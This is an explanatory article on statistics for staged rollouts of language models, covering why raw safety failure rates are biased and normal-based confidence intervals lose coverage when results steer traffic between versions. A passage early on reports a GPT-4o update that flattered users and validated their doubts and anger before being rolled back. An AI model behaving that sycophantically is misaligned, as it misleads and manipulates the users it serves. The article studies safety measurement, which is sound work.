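# Confidence intervals for safety failure rates when rollout results steer traffic between model versions

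## What does a staged rollout measure, and what should its interval promise?

In a staged rollout, a developer sends a small part of a software service's traffic to a new version first, and the rest later if nothing goes wrong. Web services and phone apps have been updated this way for years, and developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do the same with some of their updates. Tests before release never reproduce everything that real users do, so the early part of a rollout is a measurement as well as a precaution. The developer compares how often the new and old versions fail, then decides how much traffic the new version should get next.

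Safety failures, such as a chatbot helping a user plan violence, are usually reported as a rate with a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance. The textbook formulas for both assume that the amount of data does not depend on the results. Many rollouts violate this assumption because a version that starts badly loses traffic, so little further data arrives that could show the bad start was bad luck.

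Here, the *candidate* is the new version, and the *incumbent* is the version already serving users. A *stage* is a period during which the developer keeps the traffic split constant. A version's *share* is the fraction of a stage's traffic that goes to it. If software assigns conversations at random, the share is also the probability that any given conversation goes to that version.

### Fixed ramps, gated ramps and bandits

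The basic form of staged rollout is the canary release, which Google's *Canarying Releases* defines as a partial, time-limited deployment of a change, together with an evaluation that helps decide whether the rollout continues. A small part of the service runs the candidate, and the rest is the control. If the candidate fails on 20% of its requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, its failures affect only 1% of all requests. Engineers who watch only the overall failure rate can therefore miss the fault, so Google advises them to break their metrics down by version.

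A canary can have one stage or several. In a *fixed ramp*, the developer sets the share of users for every stage before the release begins. Apple's *Release a version update in phases*, the company's instructions to app developers, describes a seven-day ramp that reaches 1% of users on the first day, then 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50% on the following days, and everyone on the seventh.

In a *gated ramp*, the developer uses the results so far to decide whether to raise the candidate's share of traffic, hold it or halt the rollout. Google's chapter describes one in which a larger stage starts only after a smaller one has passed, and the rollout is paused or rolled back if the candidate's error rate differs too much from the control's. *Safe Velocity* (2019) examines hundreds of rollouts at Microsoft Office in which each widening of the audience was a controlled experiment with its own pass criterion.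 AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers a ready-made gate for machine-learning models, which lets customers move a small portion of traffic to an updated model and watch it for a "baking period". Under AWS's *Auto-Rollback Configuration and Monitoring*, a single alarm in the monitoring period sends all traffic back to the old version.

In *bandit allocation*, an algorithm decides how to split traffic between versions. The name comes from a gambler who must spend money on each play to learn which of several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") pays best. In the bandit literature, a version is an "arm" and a stage is a "batch". Thompson sampling, in its simplest form, gives each version a share equal to the probability, given the data so far, that it is the best one. Epsilon-greedy sends most traffic to the version with the best record and spreads a small fraction, epsilon, at random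 over all versions. Upper confidence bound (UCB) rules rate each version by the most favourable value that is still plausible given its data, which tends to raise the ratings of versions with little data.

Allocation is *adaptive* when later shares depend on earlier outcomes. Bandits and gated ramps are adaptive. A fixed ramp is not, however steeply its shares rise, because the developer could have written them down before the first conversation. Whether a ramp is adaptive depends on what the developer does, whatever the settings are called. Apple allows pauses of up to 30 days in total, and a developer who pauses because the crash reports look bad turns a fixed ramp into a gated one. On Google's app store, the share rises only when somebody raises it by hand, according to Google's *Release app updates with staged rollouts*. The ramp is adaptive if that person looks at the failures first.

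### Rollouts of language models

A staged rollout measures only the failures that somebody has defined and counted, and a confidence interval does not account for the others. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that did well in a pre-launch A/B test, which compared two versions of the model on a small number of live users. OpenAI rolled the update out on 24 and 25 April 2025, found over the following weekend that the model was flattering users and validating their doubts and anger, and began a full rollback on 28 April. The A/B test had relied on signals such as thumbs-up ratings and did not adequately measure sycophancy.

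A year later, in April 2026, Anthropic traced complaints about its coding product to three changes. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company promised to gradually roll out any change that might make the model less intelligent, with "soak periods" in which the change runs for a while before it goes further. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) includes a canary stage for AI agents, with rollback triggers such as alerts for leaked data and abnormal tool use. According to *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), canary release is standard for ordinary software but has received little formal treatment for models whose data shift over time.

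Researchers have meanwhile studied more automatic schemes. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, treated a phased release as a batched bandit and computed each new traffic share from earlier outcomes, subject to a budget for harm. Their algorithm aims to quickly reach a 50% share, which they call the "max-power stage" because an even split gives the most precise comparison when the two versions' outcomes vary equally. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Model Deployment* (2025) evaluated bandits for choosing between a newly trained model and the one in service.

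For language models, the usual problem is routing, which means choosing which of several models should answer a prompt. Li and Li (2025), in *Near-Optimal Online Deployment and Routing for Streaming LLMs*, proposed an algorithm with two time scales. At the start of each stage, it selects the models to deploy by a UCB rule, which adds to each model's average score an allowance that shrinks as the model receives more queries. Within the stage, it splits incoming queries among the deployed models and updates their scores after each answer. They tested it in simulations on RouterBench, a benchmark with scores and costs for individual queries. Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, studied routing when only a limited number of answers can be scored. Lee and Wong (2026), in *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets*, simulated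 4,800 requests in which both the mix of requests and the models changed. They point out that ordinary routing reveals only how the chosen model handled a prompt, not how another model would have handled it.

In this routing work, the reward is the quality or usefulness of answers, often weighed against cost. None of these papers describes an AI developer using a bandit to shift live traffic based on safety outcomes. It is safer to assume that developers currently use a gated ramp, which is enough to cause the statistical problem.

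### A running example

Take a developer who plans three stages of 1,000,000 conversations each. The candidate gets 1% of the first stage, 10% of the second if the results allow, and 50% of the third if they still allow. Software assigns the conversations at random. The *failure rate* of a version is the probability that a conversation with it contains a defined safety failure, and the *margin* is the candidate's failure rate minus the incumbent's. Unknown to the developer, both versions fail in 1 conversation in 10,000, so the true margin is zero. If the ramp runs to the end, the expected counts are these:

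| Stage | Candidate share | Candidate conversations | Expected candidate failures | Incumbent conversations | Expected incumbent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10,000 | 1 | 990,000 | 99 |
| 2 | 10% | 100,000 | 10 | 900,000 | 90 |
| 3 | 50% | 500,000 | 50 | 500,000 | 50 |
| All | | 610,000 | 61 | 2,390,000 | 239 |

The first decision to raise the share thus rests on about one expected failure.

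Rates of this size occur in practice. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replayed old conversations through a new model to make forecasts, then compared these with what OpenAI's models did in production. For GPT-5.4, they found 63.4 failures per 100,000 assistant turns for harassment, 13.7 for violence, 11.4 for non-violent wrongdoing and 3.7 for self-harm. Rates per conversation would be somewhat higher, since a conversation can contain several turns.

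### The ordinary interval

Suppose a version has had $n$ conversations and $X$ of them contained a failure. The ordinary estimate of its failure rate is $\hat p = X/n$. The *standard error* measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the truth by chance, and for independent yes-or-no outcomes the usual formula is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

The ordinary 95% *confidence interval* runs from $\hat p - 1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$ to $\hat p + 1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$, because a normal distribution has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. The estimated margin is the difference between the two estimates, and its standard error is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

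If the ramp finishes with exactly the expected counts, the candidate has 61 failures in 610,000 conversations. That is a rate of 10.0 per 100,000 with a standard error of 1.3, which gives an interval from 7.5 to 12.5. The incumbent has almost four times the data, so its interval is narrower, from 8.7 to 11.3. The interval for the margin between the two rates is zero plus or minus 2.8 per 100,000.

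The *coverage* of such an interval is how often it would contain the true value over repetitions of the whole rollout. A 95% interval should have coverage of at least 95%. Each imagined repetition starts again at stage 1 with fresh conversations and applies the same gate. Repetitions that the developer halts count along with those that reach 50%. Coverage therefore depends on the gate even if it never closed in the actual rollout, because it could have closed.

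The formula approximately achieves this under two assumptions, both of which adaptive allocation undermines. The first is that the sample size is unrelated to the outcomes. Suppose the developer halts if the candidate produces three or more failures in stage 1. By chance, this happens to our ordinary candidate about 8% of the time. In those rollouts, $n$ stays at 10,000 and the estimated rate is at least 30 per 100,000, three times the true rate, with no later data to dilute it. The other rollouts collect at least 100,000 further conversations. The final sample size therefore depends on the early failures, whereas the formula assumes that the developer chose $n$ beforehand.

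The second assumption is that the estimate is approximately normal. With a sample size chosen beforehand and enough failures, the central limit theorem justifies this, because the estimate is an average of many independent outcomes. Under the gate just described, repeated rollouts would produce estimates from samples of very different sizes, some of 10,000 conversations and some of 610,000, depending on the early results. The distribution of these estimates need not be approximately normal. The normal approximation is valid again under a condition called stability, which requires the ratio of each version's sample size to some number fixed in advance to approach 1 as data grow.

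### Three targets

Coverage also presupposes a "true value", which could be a version's failure rate on the traffic it received, its failure rate on all traffic, or the margin on the same traffic. Reports of rollouts easily confuse these three. In the running example, the two failure rates are equal because nothing changes over time. Suppose instead that usage changes, so that both versions fail at 5 per 100,000 in stage 1, 10 in stage 2 and 15 in stage 3, and that the ramp runs to the end with failures at their expected numbers.

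On the traffic it received, the candidate's failure rate is then 14.0 per 100,000, because 82% of its conversations fell in the third stage, when failures were most common. The incumbent's rate is 9.0, because it handled most of its traffic earlier. Yet the two versions have the same failure rate within each stage, and over all traffic, with each stage counting for a third, both rates are 10. A developer who subtracts one pooled rate from the other gets a difference of 5 per 100,000, about three standard errors from zero, and wrongly concludes that the candidate fails about 50% more often than the incumbent. This error can occur with a fixed ramp as well as an adaptive one.

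Under adaptive allocation, earlier outcomes determine the traffic shares, and the shares determine how much each stage counts in the rate on traffic received. The rate being estimated therefore changes from one repetition of the rollout to the next. It is a good description of what users experienced but a poor forecast of what will happen at full release.

The forecast is the candidate's failure rate on all traffic. Estimating it requires the candidate's conversations to be representative of all conversations, or a correction where they are not. Apple draws its random sample only from users with automatic updates, but anyone can download the new version manually. Google's app store lets developers limit a rollout to chosen countries. Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, business accounts, OpenAI API traffic and conversations with attached files, and they state that their rates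 describe the remaining traffic.

When deciding whether to replace one version with another, the natural quantity to estimate is the difference in their failure rates on the same traffic. Google's chapter warns against comparing a service before and after a change, since a Monday release may mean comparing a working day with a weekend. Data from Williams and colleagues support this warning for language models. At the median across categories, failure rates varied more within a single deployment than between one deployment and the next, although changes to system prompts (standing instructions to the model) complicate that comparison. Versions that run side by side in one stage face the same conditions. *Odds-ratio* methods rely on this. In *Odds-Ratio Thompson Sampling* (2026), a later batch can reuse the comparison between the arms (here, model versions), but not their separate rates.

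Two versions can have a margin near zero while both fail too often. Google notes that the canary and the control can deteriorate together, for instance when they share infrastructure, and recommends absolute measures alongside the comparison. A safety rollout therefore needs one interval for the margin and another for the candidate's failure rate on all traffic, each with its own stated 95% coverage.

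## Why is the raw failure rate biased once results steer traffic?

Both intervals would naturally start from the raw failure rate, which is the number of failures divided by the number of conversations. An estimate is *biased* if its average over many repetitions of the rollout differs from the true value. The raw rate is unbiased if the developer fixes the sample size beforehand, however rare failures are. It becomes biased when the amount of later data depends on early results, even if the true failure rates never change.

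The candidate's raw failure rate is too high on average because later data correct a low early rate more than a high one. If the candidate happens to fail often in the first stage, the developer cuts its share of traffic, so few new conversations arrive and its final rate stays close to the early one. If it happens to fail rarely, it receives more traffic, and the new conversations, which fail at the true rate, bring its final rate up towards that rate.

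Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that measured rewards are too low on average under common bandit algorithms, including epsilon-greedy and a UCB rule. A failure is the opposite of a reward, so measured failure rates are too high on average. The proof needs two conditions. First, if the algorithm picks a version, it would also have picked that version with a better record, all else being equal. Second, when the algorithm passes over a version, that version's results don't affect which other version it picks. With only two versions, the first condition is enough.

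Their smallest example uses three conversations. Versions A and B handle one each, and the third goes to the version with the better record, or to A if they are tied. A misses the third conversation only if it failed its first and B did not, in which case A's measured failure rate stays at 100%. If the true failure rates are $q_A$ and $q_B$, the bias in A's measured rate is $\tfrac12 q_A(1-q_A)(1-q_B)$. When both true rates are 10%, A's measured rate averages 14%.

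### Sampling, stopping and choosing

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, called the title of that earlier paper misleading for practitioners, because its theorem covers only a version and an end date that are both fixed in advance. They separate three ways in which results can influence an estimate. In terms of failure rates, each has this effect when it acts alone:

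| What depends on the results | Example | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The developer shifts traffic towards the version with fewer failures | Too high |
| Stopping | The developer ends the test when failures mount up | Too high |
| Stopping | The developer ends the test once the results look good | Too low |
| Choosing | The developer reports only the version with the fewest failures | Too low |

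When several of these effects act together, the net bias can be upward or downward. Shin and colleagues proved that when one UCB algorithm picks the best version, that version's observed average reward is always biased upward, even though the algorithm's sampling rule alone would bias it downward.

Stopping alone can cause a large bias. If a developer runs a version until its first failure and then reports one failure divided by the number of conversations, the average reported rate is $p\ln(1/p)/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the true rate. For a true rate of 1 per 1,000, the average reported rate is 6.9 per 1,000.

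A single formula from the same paper covers both sampling and stopping. Let $N$ be the version's final number of conversations and $\hat p$ its measured failure rate. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p]-p=-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat p,N)}{\mathbb{E}[N]},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over repetitions and the covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}$, is negative if high measured rates tend to go with small samples. This is what happens when failures cost a version traffic, so the bias is positive. The formula follows from the fact that totals remain unbiased: the expected number of failures, $\mathbb{E}[\hat p N]$, equals $p\,\mathbb{E}[N]$ under any rule that uses only past results. Subtracting $\mathbb{E}[\hat p]\,\mathbb{E}[N]$ from both sides gives the covariance on the left, and dividing by $\mathbb{E}[N]$ gives the result. Adding up failures and conversations over many similar rollouts and then dividing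 would therefore give the right rate in the long run, whereas averaging the rollouts' separate rates would not.

### A gate that closes on any failure

For example, a candidate might have a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and receive 1,000 conversations in the first stage. Any failure halts the candidate; otherwise it is promoted and receives 9,000 more. The number of failures in each stage follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare, independent events, with a mean of 1 in the first stage and 9 in the second.

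The chance of no failures in the first stage is $e^{-1}$, or 36.8%, so the developer halts this candidate 63.2% of the time. First-stage failures average 1 over all repetitions, and all of them occur in halted ones. Halted versions therefore average $1/0.632=1.58$ failures in 1,000 conversations. Promoted versions have no failures in their first 1,000 conversations and an average of 9 in the next 9,000, which makes 0.90 per 1,000. The average over all rollouts is

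$$0.632\times1.58+0.368\times0.90=1.33\text{ per }1{,}000,$$

which is a third too high. The totals are still right: an average rollout has 4,311 conversations and 4.31 failures.

The raw rate is therefore biased upward for halted versions and downward for promoted ones. A halted version's rate cannot be below 1 per 1,000, since a single failure is enough to produce that rate. A promoted version's record always includes the 1,000 failure-free conversations required for promotion. If the developer publishes rates only for promoted versions, those versions will look 10% safer than they are. Someone who also saw the halted versions' records might conclude that the gate had kept out versions 76% worse than those it let through, although all the versions in this example are equally safe.

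Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2020), in *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits*, describe a company that tests prototypes of an online service and drops those whose measured revenue never passes a threshold. Among the dropped prototypes, measured revenue is too low on average, even though it is too high on average over all outcomes. They warn that a company that considered only the overall bias might wrongly conclude that the dropped prototypes are even worse than they look. The paper also considers a test of two versions that ends when one is far enough ahead, and shows that the measured difference is biased in favor of the leading version, whichever version is really better. Similarly, according to *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early*, clinical trials that stop because a treatment seems not to work tend to underestimate its effect.

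### Coverage over all rollouts and among promoted versions

Statisticians call coverage over all repetitions of the rollout *unconditional*. *Conditional* coverage counts only repetitions that ended in a particular decision, such as promotion.

The difference matters most for a one-sided upper limit, which is the natural way to state that a version fails no more than so often. A 95% upper limit should be at or above the true rate in at least 95% of repetitions. The ordinary limit is $\hat p+1.645\,\mathrm{SE}$. The exact Poisson limit is the highest rate at which so few failures would still have a 5% chance of occurring. In the example, their coverage is as follows:

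| Upper limit | Halted versions | Promoted versions | All rollouts | 10,000 conversations, no gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 88.4% | 95.7% | 93.3% |
| Exact Poisson | 100% | 94.5% | 98.0% | 97.1% |

For a halted version, both limits are always high enough, because one failure in 1,000 conversations already puts the ordinary limit at 2.6 per 1,000 and the exact limit at 4.7. For a promoted version, the ordinary limit is too low when the 10,000 conversations contain five or fewer failures, and the exact limit is too low when they contain four or fewer. The ordinary limit reaches 95% over all rollouts only because it never misses for halted versions, where a reassuring limit is of little use. The last column separates the effect of the gate from the weakness of the ordinary formula when failures are few. Looking only at promoted versions raises the ordinary limit's miss rate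 from 6.7% to 11.6%, and the exact limit's from 2.9% to 5.5%.

The kind of coverage a report needs depends on who reads it and when. A developer who publishes every rollout, including halted ones, can reasonably promise unconditional coverage. Users usually see figures only for versions that reached them, so a report for users needs coverage conditional on the version reaching them. *Conditional Estimation in Two-stage Adaptive Designs* (2016) makes the same argument about medicine. Regulators use a trial's results only if the trial was not stopped for futility, so it is reasonable to require that estimates be unbiased among the trials that continued.

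The gap also appears with common outcomes. *Confidence intervals for adaptive trial designs II* (Robertson, Burnett and colleagues, 2024) simulated a trial of a cannabis extract for muscle stiffness. The trial could stop halfway if the extract was clearly working. The ordinary 95% interval contained the true effect in 94.5% of all simulated trials but only 90.7% of those that stopped early. With a stronger assumed effect, only 24% of trials continued to the second stage, and the interval contained the true effect in 89.7% of those.

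Statisticians can construct intervals that have the right coverage after each decision (conditional coverage), but these are wider. In the first of those simulations, one such interval was on average 90% wider than the ordinary one, and a refined version was 12% wider. *Confidence intervals for two-stage adaptive designs with subpopulation selection* (2026) also reports that intervals with conditional coverage are wider. Its method works for two stages, and the paper leaves designs with more stages as an open problem, so the method doesn't yet cover rollouts with three or more.

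### When the bias is small

For a gate with two stages, the size of the overall bias is easy to work out. Let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the planned numbers of conversations. Over all rollouts, the first-stage rate is unbiased, so its excess among halted versions balances its shortfall among promoted ones. Halted versions keep the whole excess in their final rate, while promoted versions keep only a fraction $n_1/(n_1+n_2)$ of the shortfall. The bias that remains is

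$$\frac{n_2}{n_1+n_2}\times P(\text{halt})\times(\text{average excess among halted versions}).$$

In the example, this is $0.9\times0.632\times0.58=0.33$ per 1,000. A more lenient gate or a larger first stage reduces it. Here are two alternatives with the same true rate of 1 per 1,000 and a second stage that is again nine times as large as the first:

| First stage | Developer halts at | Chance of halt | Halted average | Promoted average | Overall average |
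|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 failure | 63% | 1.58 | 0.90 | 1.33 |
| 1,000 | 3 failures | 8% | 3.29 | 0.98 | 1.17 |
| 100,000 | 121 failures | 2% | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.005 |

When about 100 failures are expected in the first stage and the gate rarely halts a version, the bias is negligible for promoted versions and half a percent overall. For the few halted versions, the raw failure rate is still a quarter too high on average. *Conditionally unbiased estimation in phase II/III clinical trials with early stopping* found a similar pattern in simulated drug trials, where the ordinary estimate became more biased as the requirement for continuing got stricter.

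Lengthening the second stage does not remove the bias. If it were infinitely long, promoted versions would average exactly 1.00 per 1,000, but the overall average would rise to 1.37 because halted versions would still have only their first 1,000 conversations. *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) describes an extreme case in which the first result alone decides whether a version is ever tried again. The version's measured average then never converges to its true average, although its expected sample size grows without limit.

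Bandit rules that keep returning to every version do better. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, calculated the bias under UCB rules in long experiments. For a version that is clearly worse than the best, the bias is roughly proportional to the square of the standard error, so it soon becomes small relative to the standard error. For a single best version, it is smaller still. But if several versions tie for best, the bias measured in standard errors shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\log T}$, where $T$ is the total number of observations.

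When versions are tied, the true margin between them is zero. With three tied versions and 1,000 normally distributed observations, a one-sided test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 6.8%, and with 10,000 observations the rate is still 6.6%. Here, a false alarm means concluding that a version fails more often than it does. A one-sided test in the other direction errs less often than intended, and in an ordinary two-sided interval the two distortions largely cancel.

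### Why removing the bias is not enough

Suppose the developer in the halt-on-failure example knew that the overall bias was 0.33 per 1,000 and subtracted it from every measured rate. The estimates would then be unbiased over all rollouts, but the average for promoted versions, already too low at 0.90, would fall to 0.57. The ordinary upper limit, lowered by the same amount, would cover the true rate for only 54% of promoted versions. Its coverage over all rollouts would fall from 95.7% to 83%. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (2022) quotes work saying that most available corrections target overall bias and do little about conditional bias.

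The developer could instead remove the bias among promoted versions by using only the 9,000 conversations after the first stage. The failure rate in those conversations equals the true rate on average, but the ordinary upper limit still falls below the true rate 11.6% of the time because it is a poor approximation with so few failures. Weighting outcomes by their assignment probabilities can also remove bias, but in simulations by Nie and colleagues it more than doubled the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the estimate and the true value.

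A confidence interval needs the right width and shape as well as the right centre. *Confidence intervals for adaptive trial designs I* (Robertson, Burnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that selection or stopping can make an estimate's distribution non-normal, and subtracting a constant from every estimate doesn't change that.

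## Why does the normal approximation fail?

The normal approximation fails under adaptive allocation because the sample size depends on the failures, not merely because it is random. The number of users in a given week is also random, but it is unrelated to how often the model fails. Among weeks with the same number of users, the estimate is therefore approximately normal, with the standard error that the formula gives.

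### Lai and Wei's stability condition

In 1982, the statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Ching Zong Wei found a condition under which adaptive data can be treated like ordinary data. Let $N$ be the number of conversations a version has received by the end of the rollout. The allocation is *stable* if, for each version, there is a non-random number $n^*$ such that

$$\frac{N}{n^*}\to 1 \text{ in probability,}\qquad n^*\to\infty,$$

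as the rollout grows. The number $n^*$ may depend on the true failure rates, which nobody knows, but it must not depend on luck. A fixed ramp is stable because the developer chooses the shares beforehand.

Praharaj and Khamaru (2025), in *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms*, explain why this condition gives a normal limit. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if the version's $i$-th conversation contains a failure and 0 otherwise, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of a single outcome. The error of the measured rate, in standard errors, is then

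$$\frac{\sqrt{N}\,(\hat p-p)}{\sigma}=\sqrt{\frac{n^*}{N}}\;\times\;\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{n^*}}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Y_i-p).$$

Under stability, the first factor approaches 1. Each term in the sum averages zero given everything that happened before it, because past results can influence which version handles a conversation but not whether that version then fails. Such terms are called martingale differences, and the main condition for a central limit theorem to apply to them is that their accumulated variance settles to a constant. Here that variance is $N/n^*$, so stability also meets this condition.

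Stability describes what would happen over many repetitions of the rollout, so a developer cannot verify it from a single rollout. The candidate's share of traffic may have risen smoothly from 10% to 90% because the candidate is better or because it had few failures by chance in the first stage.

### Two equally good versions

Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2020) proved in *Inference for Batched Bandits* that common bandit algorithms lack stability when two versions are equally good. Their main theorem concerns Thompson sampling with two stages of $n$ observations each. The first stage splits traffic evenly, and the algorithm sets the shares for the second within limits that keep them away from 0 and 1. If the true margin is zero, the usual Z-statistic, which is the error of the estimated margin divided by its standard error, does not approach a normal distribution as $n$ grows.

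The proof starts with the candidate's share of second-stage traffic. Thompson sampling sets this share to the probability that the candidate is the better version. For a large first stage, that probability is approximately $\Phi(-D)$, where $D$ is the estimated margin after the first stage, in standard errors, and $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If the true margin is zero, $D$ is approximately standard normal however large the stage is, because the estimated margin and its standard error shrink together. Applying $\Phi$ to a standard normal variable gives a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Apart from the floor and ceiling, the share is therefore as likely to be near 20% as near 80%, and more data does not make it more predictable. If the true margin is not zero, $D$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt n$, and the share goes to the floor or the ceiling.

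The next step is to see what a random share does to the final estimate. Let $u$ be the candidate's share of both stages together. The limit that Zhang and colleagues derived simplifies to

$$Z=cD+\sqrt{1-c^2}\,E,\qquad c^2=\frac{1}{8u(1-u)},$$

where $E$ is standard normal and independent of $D$. If $u$ were a constant, the two parts would add up to a standard normal variable. But $u$ depends on $D$. A lopsided first stage leads to a lopsided second stage, which moves $u$ away from one half and raises $c$. The largest first-stage errors therefore get the most weight in the final estimate, and extreme values of $Z$ are too common.

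With only two stages, the normal approximation is slightly off. If the floor is 5% and the ceiling 95%, $c^2$ ranges from 0.50 to 0.63. The variance of $Z$ is then 1.05 instead of 1, and the ordinary 95% interval for the margin covers zero about 94.6% of the time. With more stages, chance results early on can affect traffic for longer. Zhang and colleagues simulated 25 stages of 100 observations with a true margin of zero, and their Z-statistics visibly departed from the normal curve.

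They also proved that the second-stage share stays random under epsilon-greedy and under a UCB rule with a floor. Both rules give the maximum share of traffic to the version that looks better after the first stage and the minimum to the other. When two versions are equally good, each has an even chance of getting the maximum, depending on the first-stage results.

### Why small margins are enough

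Two versions of a language model rarely have exactly the same failure rate. Zhang and colleagues showed that any fixed non-zero difference between the rates restores stability if every version keeps a constant minimum share of traffic, but the amount of data needed depends on the size of the difference.

Suppose the incumbent fails in 10 of every 100,000 conversations and the candidate in 11, and the first stage gives each version 500,000 conversations. The standard error of the estimated margin is about 2 per 100,000, so the true margin of 1 per 100,000 is half a standard error. Under Thompson sampling without a floor, the candidate's second-stage share would fall between 4% and 78% in the middle 80% of repetitions. If the first stage were a hundred times larger, the true margin would be about five standard errors, and the share would almost always be close to zero. But a true margin of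 0.1 per 100,000 would then be half a standard error, and the share would be as unpredictable as before.

In mathematical terms, convergence to the normal distribution is not *uniform*. The approximation becomes good for any fixed non-zero margin as the stage grows, but at every stage size it is still poor for some non-zero margin. A developer who doesn't know the margin therefore cannot tell whether a stage is large enough. The bootstrap, which estimates an interval by repeatedly resampling the data, doesn't solve this problem because its validity also relies on uniform convergence.

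Zhang and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation of Thompson sampling with 25 stages and shares kept between 5% and 95%. Coverage fell below 95% when the margin was zero or small relative to the noise in a single outcome. The outcomes were normally distributed with known variance, so neither skewed data nor a poorly estimated standard error can explain the shortfall. In another simulation, with 25 observations per stage, shares between 10% and 90% and an estimated variance, the ordinary test for a zero margin produced too many false positives.

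For safety failures, the margin between versions is very small relative to the noise. If a candidate doubles the failure rate from 10 to 20 per 100,000, the margin is 0.0001, while the standard deviation of a single outcome is about 0.01. The ratio of margin to noise is therefore about 0.01, and telling the two versions apart reliably takes hundreds of thousands of conversations.

*Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) argues that adaptive experiments seldom collect much data after the algorithm has settled on the better version, because people use them precisely when their budget is limited. The paper accepts that if an experiment ran forever, most algorithms would eventually settle and almost all the data would come from a constant split, but the time this takes depends on the unknown margin between the versions. A rollout,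 too, usually ends soon after the developer has made up their mind.

### What happens to the version with less traffic

In an example from Hadad and colleagues, two versions with identical outcome distributions each get half the traffic in the first half of the experiment. In the second half, the version with the better record gets 90% and the other gets 10%. They simulated this experiment a million times, with a million observations each time.

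A version that leads after the first half ends up with 70% of all observations, about a third of them from the first half, while a version that trails ends up with 30%, five-sixths of them from the first half. The ordinary failure rate is therefore biased upward, as in the earlier examples.

Inverse probability weighting, which divides each outcome by the probability that its version was assigned, removes the bias. An outcome from the first half gets a weight of 2. An outcome from the second half gets a weight of 1.1 if its version led and 10 if it trailed. The second half therefore adds nine times as much variance to a version's estimate if that version trailed as it does if the version led.

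The following table gives the average error and standard deviation of a version's measured failure rate in this design. Both are in units of the standard error for a version that gets half the traffic throughout.

| Version after the first half | Ordinary: average error | Ordinary: spread | Weighted: average error | Weighted: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leads, then gets 90% | −0.28 | 0.80 | −0.40 | 0.79 |
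| Trails, then gets 10% | +0.66 | 1.11 | +0.40 | 1.69 |
| All repetitions | +0.19 | 1.07 | 0 | 1.37 |

The weighted estimate thus follows a mixture of a narrow distribution and one about twice as wide. This mixture has heavier tails than a normal distribution with the same overall spread. If an analyst based the width of every interval on the overall spread of 1.37, the interval would contain the true rate 99.8% of the time for a leading version but only 88% for a trailing one. Hadad and colleagues conclude that a normal limit requires the variability of the estimate to be predictable. They add that a floor on the shares does not guarantee this, and in this example the normal approximation fails even though no share falls below 10%.

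Analysts normally calculate the ordinary estimate's standard error from each version's actual sample size. In this symmetrical design, the resulting two-sided 95% interval for a version's failure rate has exactly the right coverage in large samples, but its errors fall mostly on one side. For a leading version, a one-sided 95% upper limit is below the true rate 8.3% of the time instead of 5%. For a trailing version, a one-sided 95% lower limit is above the true rate 9.5% of the time. The developer is therefore too likely to understate the leading version's failure rate, and even more likely to overstate the trailing version's.

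The normal approximation still holds for the margin. Whichever version leads, the traffic ends up split 70 to 30, so the standard error of the margin is the same in every repetition. The value of $c$ in the earlier formula is then constant and the Z-statistic is normal, even though each version's own sample size is unstable. Stability is therefore sufficient for a normal limit but not strictly necessary, and Praharaj and Khamaru call it "nearly necessary". With a third stage under the same rule, the standard error of the margin would vary between repetitions. It would be 18% larger when one version led twice and had 77% of the traffic than when each version led once and had 50%.

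### Where the trouble lies in a gated ramp

The theorem concerns bandits, which compare versions with each other, whereas a gate often compares the candidate's failure rate with a threshold. The bandit's second-stage share was unpredictable because the true margin was close to zero, the value at which the algorithm switches its preference. A gate switches its decision at the threshold, so the same reasoning suggests that a gated ramp will have difficulties when the candidate's true failure rate is close to the threshold. Chance then decides whether the candidate ends with a small sample or a large one. The sample size is predictable if the true rate is many standard errors from the threshold, because the gate almost always makes the same decision.

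For a gate with two stages, the size of the effect is easy to calculate. Let the second stage be nine times as large as the first, and suppose there are enough failures for each stage's own estimate to be approximately normal. The ordinary two-sided 95% interval for the candidate's failure rate then has this coverage over all rollouts:

| Position of the threshold, in first-stage standard errors | Chance of halt | Coverage |
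|---|---|---|
| 2 below the true rate | 97.7% | 97.0% |
| 1 below | 84.1% | 96.4% |
| At the true rate | 50.0% | 95.0% |
| 1 above | 15.9% | 93.6% |
| 2 above | 2.3% | 93.0% |
| 3 above | 0.1% | 94.9% |

Coverage is lowest when the candidate is safe enough to pass and the gate halts it only occasionally. With the threshold two standard errors above the true rate, the gate halts 2.3% of rollouts. The interval misses the true rate in all of them, because the gate halts only when the measured rate is at least two standard errors too high. Misses among promoted versions add another 4.7%. The effect reverses when the threshold is below the true rate, because a candidate that looks much safer than it is gets promoted, and the second stage corrects the error.

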